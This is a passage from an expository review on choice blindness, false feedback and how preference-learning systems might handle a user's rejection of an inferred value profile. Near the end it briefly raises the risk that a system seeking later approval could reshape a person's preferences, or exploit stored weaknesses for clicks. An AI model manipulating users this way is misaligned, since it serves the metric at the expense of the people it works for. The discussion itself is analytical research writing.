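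Later studies have found the same effect at very different rates. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish election campaign, and people corrected 22% of the altered answers they discussed. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* found a correction rate of 40% in Argentina. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people corrected 61% of the altered answers, though 72% of people failed to correct at least one of three.

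The lowest detection rate comes from the kind of data that developers use to train chatbots. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two chatbot answers, then sometimes showed them the rejected answer as if they had chosen it. Participants noticed 9% of the swaps. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it said that Lucifer is a planet. The texts were short, the participants hadn't chosen the subjects, and the two answers were no longer side by side, so many people may have forgotten which one they picked.

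### Missing a swap or keeping quiet about it

The main criticism of this research is that people may notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, and swapped eight of the choices the participants had to explain. People objected to 56% of the swaps. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked which pairs they had manipulated, people identified 83% of the swaps they had not objected to. They rarely picked unaltered pairs, so they weren't just guessing.

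People's pupils also widened more after swaps, even ones they didn't mention, than after ordinary choices, which suggests surprise. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

| What the researchers altered | Noticed or corrected at the time | Including later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between faces, by card trick (Johansson and colleagues) | 13% | at most 26% |
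| Moral statements (Hall and colleagues) | 41% | 47% |
| Choices between chatbot answers (Wu) | 9% | not comparable |
| Choices between colour photographs, on screen (Grassi and colleagues) | 56% | 92% |
| Choices between faces, on screen (Grassi and colleagues) | 60% | 72% |

The computer task probably made people more suspicious than the card trick did. Half of the choices they had to explain were swapped, and it is easier to blame a program for an error than to suspect a researcher of sleight of hand. People also had real failures of memory. When the task used faces instead of colour photographs, they could later identify only 29% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned.

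Some people may also have had no preference that the swap could contradict. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer preference questions without holding an opinion. When the researchers dropped the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

All three explanations mean that someone reading a value profile can't assume a person agrees with it just because they don't object. The person may not remember, not care, or be too polite to complain.

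### What a yes and a no are worth

How much a verdict should change our minds depends on how often people accept accurate feedback and how often they accept false feedback:

$$\frac{P(\text{accurate} \mid \text{yes})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{yes})} = \frac{P(\text{accurate})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{accurate})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{false})}$$

If people accept both equally often, the last fraction is 1 and their "yes" tells us nothing. The same formula works for "no".

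In an experiment reported in *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), a program showed eighty people two faces and then covered them. People moved a cursor to the face they preferred. The program then revealed the face at the cursor's position, and people could press a button saying "I actually prefer the other face". On some trials, the program had swapped the faces. On others, it dragged the cursor to the wrong side. Sometimes it did both, so people got the face they wanted even though the cursor had gone to the wrong side.

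| Cursor | Accepted the face they wanted | Accepted the other face | A "yes" favours "right face" by | A "no" favours "wrong face" by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98% | 77% | 1.3 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| Dragged to the wrong side | 41% | 27% | 1.5 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

With a normal cursor, people almost never rejected the face they had chosen, so a rejection was strong evidence that the face was the wrong one. Acceptance was only weak evidence that it was the right one. When the cursor didn't work normally, people rejected the face they wanted 59% of the time, and did so very confidently. Their rejections were then almost no help in telling whether the face was the right one.

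A face seen a few seconds ago is much simpler than a value, so these ratios don't carry over to profiles, though the reversal might. Someone who thinks a quiz asked unfair questions has a reason to reject its results, whether or not they describe a particular trait accurately.

### Profiles that fit anyone

People also accept descriptions that nobody tailored to them. In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and, a week later, what they thought were their individual results. All of them had received the same text, which Forer had put together largely from an astrology book. It included lines like "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you." The students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5.

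The sketch was accurate for most of the students, since nearly everybody wants other people to like them, but it didn't distinguish one student from another. In 1955, Norman Sundberg gave students a choice between a sketch based on their own test answers and an invented one that would suit most people. They did no better than chance at picking their own.

A value profile can have the same defect. Almost anyone would say yes to "values honesty", including people whose choices gave no sign of it. This also made people more likely to agree with the random answers in Yun and colleagues' chatbot study.

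People also accept profiles that are specific and false, which vagueness can't explain. In the Swedish election study, the experimenters changed an average of 6.8 out of 12 answers, then added up the results with each participant. The total placed 92% of the participants in the opposite political camp, and all of them accepted it as their own. This is understandable, since they had just watched the experimenter count answers that seemed to be in their own handwriting.

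*Depolarizing American voters* (Strandberg, Olson and colleagues, 2020) provides the best comparison between true and false profiles. Shortly before the 2016 US election, 122 people in New York compared Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as courage and experience. For some of them, the researchers secretly moved ratings towards the middle, so that the resulting profile nearly always described the person as open-minded. The others saw their real profile. When asked to explain it, 94% of the people with a false profile justified it, as did 90% of those with a true one, so in this setting people's willingness to defend a profile was no evidence that it was correct.

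Experiments with random profiles from an algorithm are rarer. In *Dice in the Black Box* (2017), Aaron Springer, Victoria Hollis and Steve Whittaker told people that a program was judging how positive or negative their writing was. Its readings were random, but users found ways to make sense of them, and some came to trust it. The readings described a few paragraphs of writing, but people would probably be similarly tempted to make sense of random descriptions of their values.

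### When feedback changes the preference

False feedback can also change what people want afterwards. Before and after the survey, the Swedish participants marked their voting intention on a 100 mm scale. Those who had seen a false summary moved an average of 15.9 mm towards it, and 10% of them switched sides.

Not every study has found such a shift. In the Argentine experiment, nobody who initially supported one of the candidates changed their voting intention. The New Yorkers' false open-mindedness didn't change how competent they thought Clinton and Trump were. But Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) found in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* that people's views on particular issues moved towards the false answers, and that the shift lasted at least a week.

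Choosing may affect preferences even without trickery. In the traditional experiment, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall. Chen and Risen pointed out that this would happen even if choosing had no effect on preferences.

Suppose someone's true liking for two paintings is 7 and 5, but ratings are noisy and they happen to give both a 6. They will probably choose the painting they like more, and when they rate the paintings again, the ratings will tend to be closer to 7 and 5. The choice only indicates which way the ratings were likely to move, though it seems to have pulled them apart. Chen and Risen confirmed this by having some people rate the paintings twice before choosing. These people's ratings still moved apart in the direction of the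 choice they made later.

One solution is for the experimenter to control what people believe they chose. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick with 40 people and later showed them the same pairs of faces again. People picked the same face the second time in 93% of cases after an ordinary choice, but in only 57% after a swap. Noise can't explain this drop, because it would have brought people back to the face they really preferred, whereas the swap pushed them away from it.

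For people who hadn't noticed the swap, the figure was 44%. That comparison is less reliable, because people with weak preferences may be both less likely to notice and more likely to change. The researchers therefore based their main result on all the swaps, noticed or not.

Another solution is to remove the person's preferences from the choice. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues in which people chose between two holiday destinations that supposedly flashed up too quickly to read. The flashes contained only nonsense, and the screen then told people which destination they had "chosen". They later rated it more highly. Fries and Mathôt tried to repeat this result in *Does pupil dilation indicate cognitive dissonance and strength of attitude change?* but couldn't.

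The effect may also spread beyond the thing chosen. Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, had people choose between two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as a preference for cats or dogs. People became more likely to agree with a political view that their candidate revealed later, whether left-wing or right-wing. If value profiles work the same way, a person who accepts one wrong trait might move towards others that seem to go with it.

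All these experiments involve false or arbitrary feedback, but accurate feedback can change people too. Around 1970, the psychologist Milton Rokeach developed a method called value self-confrontation. Students ranked 18 values by importance, then saw that earlier students had on average put freedom first and equality eleventh. Rokeach told them this suggested that students cared more about their own freedom than about other people's, and invited them to compare their own rankings with the averages. More than a year later, their ranking of equality had risen by more than a control group's. They were also more likely to respond when a civil rights organisation wrote inviting them to join.

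Rokeach showed people a profile and also told them what was wrong with it. In the Swedish election study, the control group saw and discussed their true results without criticism, and their voting intentions moved by only 1.7 mm. A neutral display of an accurate profile may therefore change little, at least when people already know where they stand. A display that puts "freedom" at the top and "equality" near the bottom could have a larger effect, even without commentary, if the reader is ashamed of the contrast.

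Later choices that match an accepted profile may therefore show only that people are living up to it.

### Denying an unflattering trait

Most of the false feedback in these experiments was neutral or pleasant. The researchers made some New Yorkers look open-minded, and one of them said, "I'd like to think I'm a little moderate." People might have been less ready to justify a profile that made them look narrow-minded.

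There is some evidence for this. Grassi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers altered people's answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, and people noticed almost every change. But cheating is also a fact that people remember, unlike a rating of 6 on a moral question, so concern for their reputation may not be the only reason they noticed.

A cleaner test keeps the feedback the same and changes only what it means. In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test their own saliva with a strip of paper that never changed colour. Some believed this was good news about their health, and others believed it was a sign of an enzyme deficiency. Those who took it as bad news waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test. They could still believe the result, but they wanted more evidence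 than people who liked it.

People can also hide a trait they know they have. In 1971, Harold Sigall and Richard Page asked white American students to describe Black Americans. Half of the students were attached to a machine that they believed could read their real attitudes. These students gave less favourable descriptions than the others, who seem to have softened theirs. The machine was fake, so some students may have exaggerated to match what they thought it would show. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt people's denials of prejudice.

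People's denials are least informative for traits they would deny whether or not they had them, such as the preference for high-status characters that Moral Machine users rejected on the sliders. Denying a preference for pedestrians over passengers is better evidence, because hardly anyone would be embarrassed to have that preference.

### Designs that make a verdict informative

The simplest improvement is to add a control profile that belongs to someone else. Each participant sees their own profile and the control, unlabelled and in random order, and judges every trait in both. The share of traits they accept from the control shows how readily they say "yes" to anything. The British family doctors who tried to recognise their own prescribing policies took a test of this kind.

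The researchers should count only the traits on which the two profiles differ, because if both include "values honesty", accepting it from the stranger's profile isn't a mistake. They should also make sure those traits are equally flattering in both profiles. Otherwise, people could pick out their own profile just because it was more flattering, or reject it because it was less flattering.

Suppose that people accept 80% of the traits inferred from their own choices, but also 60% of the traits inferred from someone else's. For simplicity, assume that the first group of traits is accurate and the second is false. If a trait has an even chance of being accurate, a "yes" raises that chance only to 57%, while a "no" lowers it to 33%. Researchers would need about 80 independent verdicts on each kind of trait to detect the difference between 80% and 60% reliably, so they would have to estimate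 these rates from a group and then apply them to individuals.

In a less disruptive version, researchers plant one false trait in an otherwise genuine profile. The trait should be specific and believable, such as "prefers cautious options" for someone who usually took risks. Anyone who accepts it is probably not reading the rest very critically either. But researchers can't conclude much about an individual from one planted trait, because a careful reader may still let one mistake pass. They must also tell people afterwards which trait was false, since false feedback can influence people for at least a week.

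It also helps to ask people about their values before showing them the inferred profile. If a participant writes that gender doesn't matter to them and later accepts a profile that says "favours women", researchers can see the change. Koo and colleagues asked first in their study of chat histories, but the Moral Machine's designers didn't. People may still want to look good, but asking first separates what they already believed about themselves from what the profile suggested to them.

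The final step is to test later choices for which the profile and the self-description predict different things, as in the follow-up suggested for the film experiment, but with the profile shown to only a random half of the participants. The choices of those who never saw it would show whether the profile or the self-description predicts better, and any difference between the halves would be the effect of seeing the profile.

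## Ways for a learning system to use a rejection

When someone rejects a trait that a system inferred from their choices, the system can start by checking the rejection against those choices.

### Refitting without the trait

The system sets the rejected weight to zero, refits the other weights, and compares how well the two versions explain the person's past choices. The usual measure is the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the options the person picked. It is negative, and a better fit brings it closer to zero.

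Two invented cases illustrate the extremes. In one, women always cross on green, the profile gives a weight of 1 each to crossing legally and being female, and the user denies favouring women. When the program fixes the weight on being female at zero, it raises the weight on legality to 2. The total is unchanged, so every predicted probability stays the same, and so does the log-likelihood. The program must compare only the fit, because the standard penalty on large weights would still count against the user's correction.

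In the other case, someone answers 40 questions in which a high-status group faces a low-status group and nothing else differs. They save the high-status group 30 times. The best-fitting weight on status is 1.1, which gives that group a 75% chance of being saved, while a weight of zero gives it 50%. The two log-likelihoods are

$$30\ln 0.75 + 10\ln 0.25 = -22.5 \quad\text{and}\quad 40\ln 0.5 = -27.7$$

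Removing status from the model lowers the log-likelihood by 5.2. If status made no difference to this person, a drop at least that large would occur about once in a thousand times (p ≈ 0.001). The choices therefore contradict the claim that status played no part, but not the claim that it did and shouldn't have.

A quiz as short as the Moral Machine can't produce such a contradiction. If a visitor saved the women in both gender questions, removing gender from the model would lower the log-likelihood by 1.4, but a visitor who ignores gender would still give two matching answers half the time.

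The system also has to allow for the number of traits in the profile, because people are likely to object to whichever trait looks most extreme. Someone with no leanings on any of nine independent attributes has a 37% chance of showing a statistically significant leaning on at least one of them at the usual 5% level. The chance of a result as strong as the one for status is only about 1%.

Most real cases will fall between these extremes. The refit may also just move the weight to another wrong trait, which is worth checking for.

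### Questions about the disputed trait

When removing a trait makes little difference, the system needs new choices to settle the matter. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which questions to ask. The method describes each person with 32 numbers and tracks how uncertain each one is. Before asking a question, it estimates how much the answer to each candidate would help predict the person's answers to a set of target questions, then asks the one expected to help most. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to help too little compared with the first.

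The researchers tested this by replaying answers that 848 people in the United States and Britain had given to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics and immigration. One well-chosen question gave 43.5% of the improvement in prediction that a person's full record would have given, and two gave 70.1%. On average, the method stopped after about eight of 131 questions, with 93.5% of the improvement. A standard adaptive questionnaire, which places everyone on a single scale, reached at most 42% by the time it stopped. On a smaller survey of opinions and beliefs about the world, however, the two methods did about equally well.

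This efficiency comes from asking whatever helps prediction most, and learning about a disputed trait may not help at all. Suppose the target questions all come from the quiz where women cross on green. Their answers depend only on the sum of the two weights, while a separating question gives information about the difference between them. If the system starts out equally unsure about each weight, learning the difference gives it no information about the sum. The method would then value the separating question at zero and never ask it.

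A developer could fix this by targeting questions on which the profiles with and without the trait disagree. Xu and colleagues didn't test this, but a small calculation shows what it might achieve. A user who cares only about the signal saves men on green over women on red 88% of the time, whereas the profile with equal weights predicts 50%. If the two profiles start out equally likely, six such answers in a row make the user's account 97% likely. If the rival profile is instead of a user who cares only about women, two answers make the user's account 98% likely. A system can therefore detect an account that is completely wrong much faster than one that only leaves out part of the truth.

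Someone who has just denied favouring women will probably guess the purpose of the next question, so the system should mix separating questions with others. Xu and colleagues also caution that survey answers aren't behaviour, and that people's values are only modestly related to their actions. They suggest asking more questions of people whose answers don't fit the patterns in the population. Those people may also have the most reason to reject their profiles.

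### Reasons

A person who says "That's not me" rules out one explanation of their choices without supplying another. This is enough when there are only two possible explanations, but in a profile with ten traits, nine remain. Asking for a reason can narrow them down.

Hwang and colleagues, whose simulated robots learned to judge cubes by colour instead of size, built a method called ReCouPLe that uses such reasons. A language model turns a reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a list of numbers $\psi$, which defines a direction in the space the reward model uses to describe the robot's attempts. The method then splits the description $\phi$ of each attempt into a part along that direction and a remainder:

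$$\phi = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi + \phi_\perp$$

The reward is the sum of a score for each part. During training, the part that matches the reason has to explain the preference by itself, and the method pushes the remainder's score to be the same for both attempts, which keeps the system from attributing the preference to colour. A looser version only requires the part that matches the reason to make more difference than the remainder, which suits data where people choose for many different reasons.

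The table shows how often reward models trained on two tasks were correct after the researchers swapped the colours. The middle column is for a simpler method that also received the reasons but didn't stop the models from basing their rewards on other attributes.

| Task and input | No reasons | Reasons added simply | ReCouPLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up, numerical data | 60% | 62% | 82% |
| Placing, numerical data | 82% | 80% | 94% |
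| Picking up, images | 17% | 29% | 71% |
| Pushing, images | 67% | 81% | 99% |

The reason was of limited use unless the method also withheld credit from everything else. People might not have to explain every choice, since accuracy on numerical data was still 78% for judging attempts to pick up a cube when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. Rewording the reason in 16 ways, including "smaller cube is not picked", raised accuracy on that task from 82% to 87%. However, with four tasks and numerical data, ReCouPLe judged 86% of attempts to pull a cube correctly, compared with 91% for the model without reasons.

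A program wrote all the reasons, and they were true, but Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be unreliable. If a user who actually favours women says "because they crossed legally", the method will attribute the choice to legality.

People may also form their reason for a rejection only when asked for it. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which uses a language model to guide people through a dialogue about their values, argues that people seldom have ready-made preferences and instead form them by reflecting in new situations. If so, someone's answer to "why?" may be a good guide to what they will want from now on without accurately explaining why they chose as they did.

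### Discarding ambiguous choices

A system can also use a stated standard to decide which choices to learn from. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, do this for chatbot answers. They begin with a standard, such as citing primary sources, and have language models write requests where it might apply and many answers to each. One AI judge scores how well each answer meets the standard, and another scores the answer's overall quality without seeing the standard. The researchers keep only requests for which answers that meet the standard also tend to get higher quality scores, though not overwhelmingly higher.

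They then check each pair of answers. If the better answer leads by $\Delta_A$ on the standard and by $\Delta_B$ on overall quality, its "attribution ratio" is

$$AR = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)}$$

They discard pairs with a ratio below 0.6. An answer that leads by 2 points on sources but by 5 overall has a ratio of 0.4, so much of its lead probably comes from something other than sources. In one pair they kept, a user had asked for several different ways to say "thank you for your help". Both lists were polite, and they scored 10 and 9 for quality but 9 and 5 for variety, because the second mostly rearranged the same words.

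Wang and colleagues trained a small language model on the selected pairs. It scored 35.0 on a test of following instructions, compared with 31.3 when they left out the ratio and 25.7 before this training. On a legal test, leaving out the ratio lowered the score only from 47.9 to 46.7. They trained each version once, so the smaller difference could be due to chance.

The ratio compares the sizes of two leads and can't establish what caused either. If the answers with better sources are also always longer, and the judge of overall quality is rewarding length rather than sources, every pair could still have a ratio of 1.

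The method is also riskier for studying a person than for teaching a chatbot. It keeps a pair only if the preferred answer does better on the standard, so it removes the choices that go against what the person says they value. Suppose the person who saved the high-status group 30 times out of 40 denies caring about status, and the system discards 20 of those 30 choices as ambiguous. The remaining choices split ten to ten, so the person seems to be right. A system should therefore run the refit test on all the choices before it discards any.

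### How far a rejection should change the estimate

A rejection is evidence in its own right, but fallible evidence, as the experiments with false feedback showed. Suppose that people reject 80% of the false traits in their profiles and 30% of the true ones. If the system considers a trait 50% likely before the person rejects it, the probability afterwards is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = 27\%$$

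If the system had considered the trait 90% likely, one rejection would lower this only to 77%. For an embarrassing trait, people might reject a true description 70% of the time. A rejection would then lower a 50% estimate only to 47%, and a 90% estimate to 89%. These rates are invented, but researchers could estimate real ones by mixing in traits from someone else's profile. A second rejection of the same trait adds little evidence, because if the person was wrong the first time, the same cause will probably make them wrong again.

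The same arithmetic can combine a rejection with the refit test. In the quiz where women always cross on green, the choices fit both accounts equally well, so the rejection alone lowers the trait's probability from 50% to 27%. In the status example, if the system initially treats every strength of preference for status as equally likely, the choices raise the probability that the person favours high status from 50% to about 98%, and the rejection then lowers it to 96%. The estimator that Wojtowicz and colleagues use also combines edits with choices, but it treats edits as equally reliable for every trait, embarrassing or not.

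Some systems treat a rejection as final instead. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta shows people on Instagram and Facebook some of the interests it has inferred from their activity. Someone who sees "Reality TV" on the list can remove it, and the system stores the removal separately so that later inferences can't overwrite it. This is reasonable when mistakes do little harm, since a person who removes an interest by accident misses a few videos and can add it back.

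Enforcing the removal is harder because the readable interests are only one layer of the recommender, and its other parts also learn from what people watch. In a randomised experiment, Guo and colleagues compared Meta's existing filter with a version that also demoted similar content. The new version reduced the reappearance of removed interests by 11.8% on the same day and by 24.0% after 28 days, but much of it remained.

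### When choices and rejections conflict

Guo and colleagues also had 393 users review the interests that Meta displayed to them, and the users rated about 88.5% of 7,261 interests as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from content they had viewed without being interested in it, and 29% were interests they no longer had. These users could agree with Meta about everything they had viewed and still reject the profile. More data wouldn't resolve this, because they and Meta disagree about what counts as an interest.

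Developers have to decide what a model should do when people's instructions conflict with their past choices, and current models handle this differently. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) gave AI models people's past choices between lotteries and the instructions those people had written for choosing. When the two suggested different choices, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang think the difference reflects how the companies train their models, but they didn't test that explanation.

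#### Following the choices

The best argument for following choices is that people are poor at describing what they want. In the same experiment, 267 people chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent, and then chose between 13 new pairs. An agent given only their earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, compared with 71% for an agent given only their instructions and 65% for one given no information about them. Two well-selected choices were as useful as the full instructions.

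People also couldn't tell which agent understood them better. When one was more accurate, they picked it 56% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Someone's confidence in their own account is therefore a weak reason to prefer it. Descriptions that Claude wrote from people's choices predicted about as well as the choices themselves, so the problem was apparently not the use of words.

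Choices are also harder to fake than denials. People may deny favouring high-status characters because the truth is unflattering. Others may deny a preference because they have something to gain. For example, a manager whose hiring software has learned that she favours graduates of her own university could reject that inference before an audit and go on hiring as before.

But Ellis and Huang scored both agents on how well they predicted later choices, so an agent that learned a person's consistent bias would score better. They acknowledge that people's true preferences may be unclear when they act on impulse or want to look good. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, go further and argue that algorithms trained on behaviour influenced by psychological biases reflect those biases rather than people's preferences.

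#### Following what people endorse on reflection

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have a certain desire. Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* that a person can also want a particular desire to be the one they act on, which Frankfurt called a second-order volition. His best-known example is an unwilling addict, who takes a drug but wants not to act on the craving. A profile that listed the drug among the addict's values would predict their behaviour but misidentify the desire they side with.

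Ashkinaze and colleagues draw on this distinction in their benchmark, describing deep values as what people want to want on reflection and shallow preferences as what they want in the moment. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds that AI systems can shape the preferences they observe. If a system has led someone to want something, giving it to them doesn't show that they are better off. Under the paper's account, judging that would also require knowing whether they had meaningful options, understood the consequences and could still change their mind.

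The main objection is that a rejection may involve no reflection. Someone who removes a trait in two seconds has thought no more than someone who clicks on a video, and may only be protecting a flattering picture of themselves. Frankfurt also described the "wanton", who doesn't care which of their desires they act on. Most people are probably like this about some things, such as which comedy to watch, and in those cases a system has little to follow except their choices.

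It is also unclear when the person should give their endorsement. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging what happened by whether the person would later prefer some readily available alternative. It concedes that this involves substantive normative commitments. But the system may have influenced those later preferences too. A system that aimed for later approval could get it by changing the person instead of serving them.

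Meta's data can support both views. Among people who had declared an interest, recommendations that matched it got more likes than others (11.55% compared with 9.90%), but people skipped them slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. The likes suggest Meta was right to follow what people declared, while the viewing time suggests people wanted those recommendations less than they thought.

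#### Keeping the trait without acting on it

A system could instead use the trait to predict what the person will do, but ignore it when making decisions for them. This would suit the Moral Machine, where users' choices and sliders differed on social status. A model could keep predicting that users will save the executive, while the car ignores status.

Kleinberg and colleagues' distinction between predicting behaviour and identifying preferences supports this approach, though they don't discuss rejected profiles. Their imaginary smart pantry can protect an owner who eats too many Doritos only if it predicts that the owner will finish any bag in the house. If the owner rejected "loves Doritos" and the pantry deleted the trait, it would lose the prediction that led it to buy small bags.

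The approach also avoids a statistical mistake. Suppose questions that vary legality and gender separately have shown that a user gives a weight of 1 each to crossing legally and being female, and the user rejects the preference for women. If women usually crossed on green in the quiz, refitting without gender would transfer much of its weight to legality, and the system would give legality more weight than the user does. The system should instead keep both weights and ignore gender only when making decisions. Refitting is right if the user says truthfully that gender played no part in their choices. The system therefore has to ask whether the user is rejecting a preference that affected their choices or denying that it affected them.

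The objection to this approach is that the system keeps a trait the person asked it to remove. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, even the nine participants with strong privacy concerns were fairly comfortable with an AI company having access to inferences about them, rating their comfort at 3.6 out of 5 on average. But participants worried that advertisers could exploit a health condition or trouble managing time, the kinds of weakness a system would store under this approach in order to help. A company that earns money from clicks has a reason to exploit such weaknesses, and users would find it hard to tell if it did.
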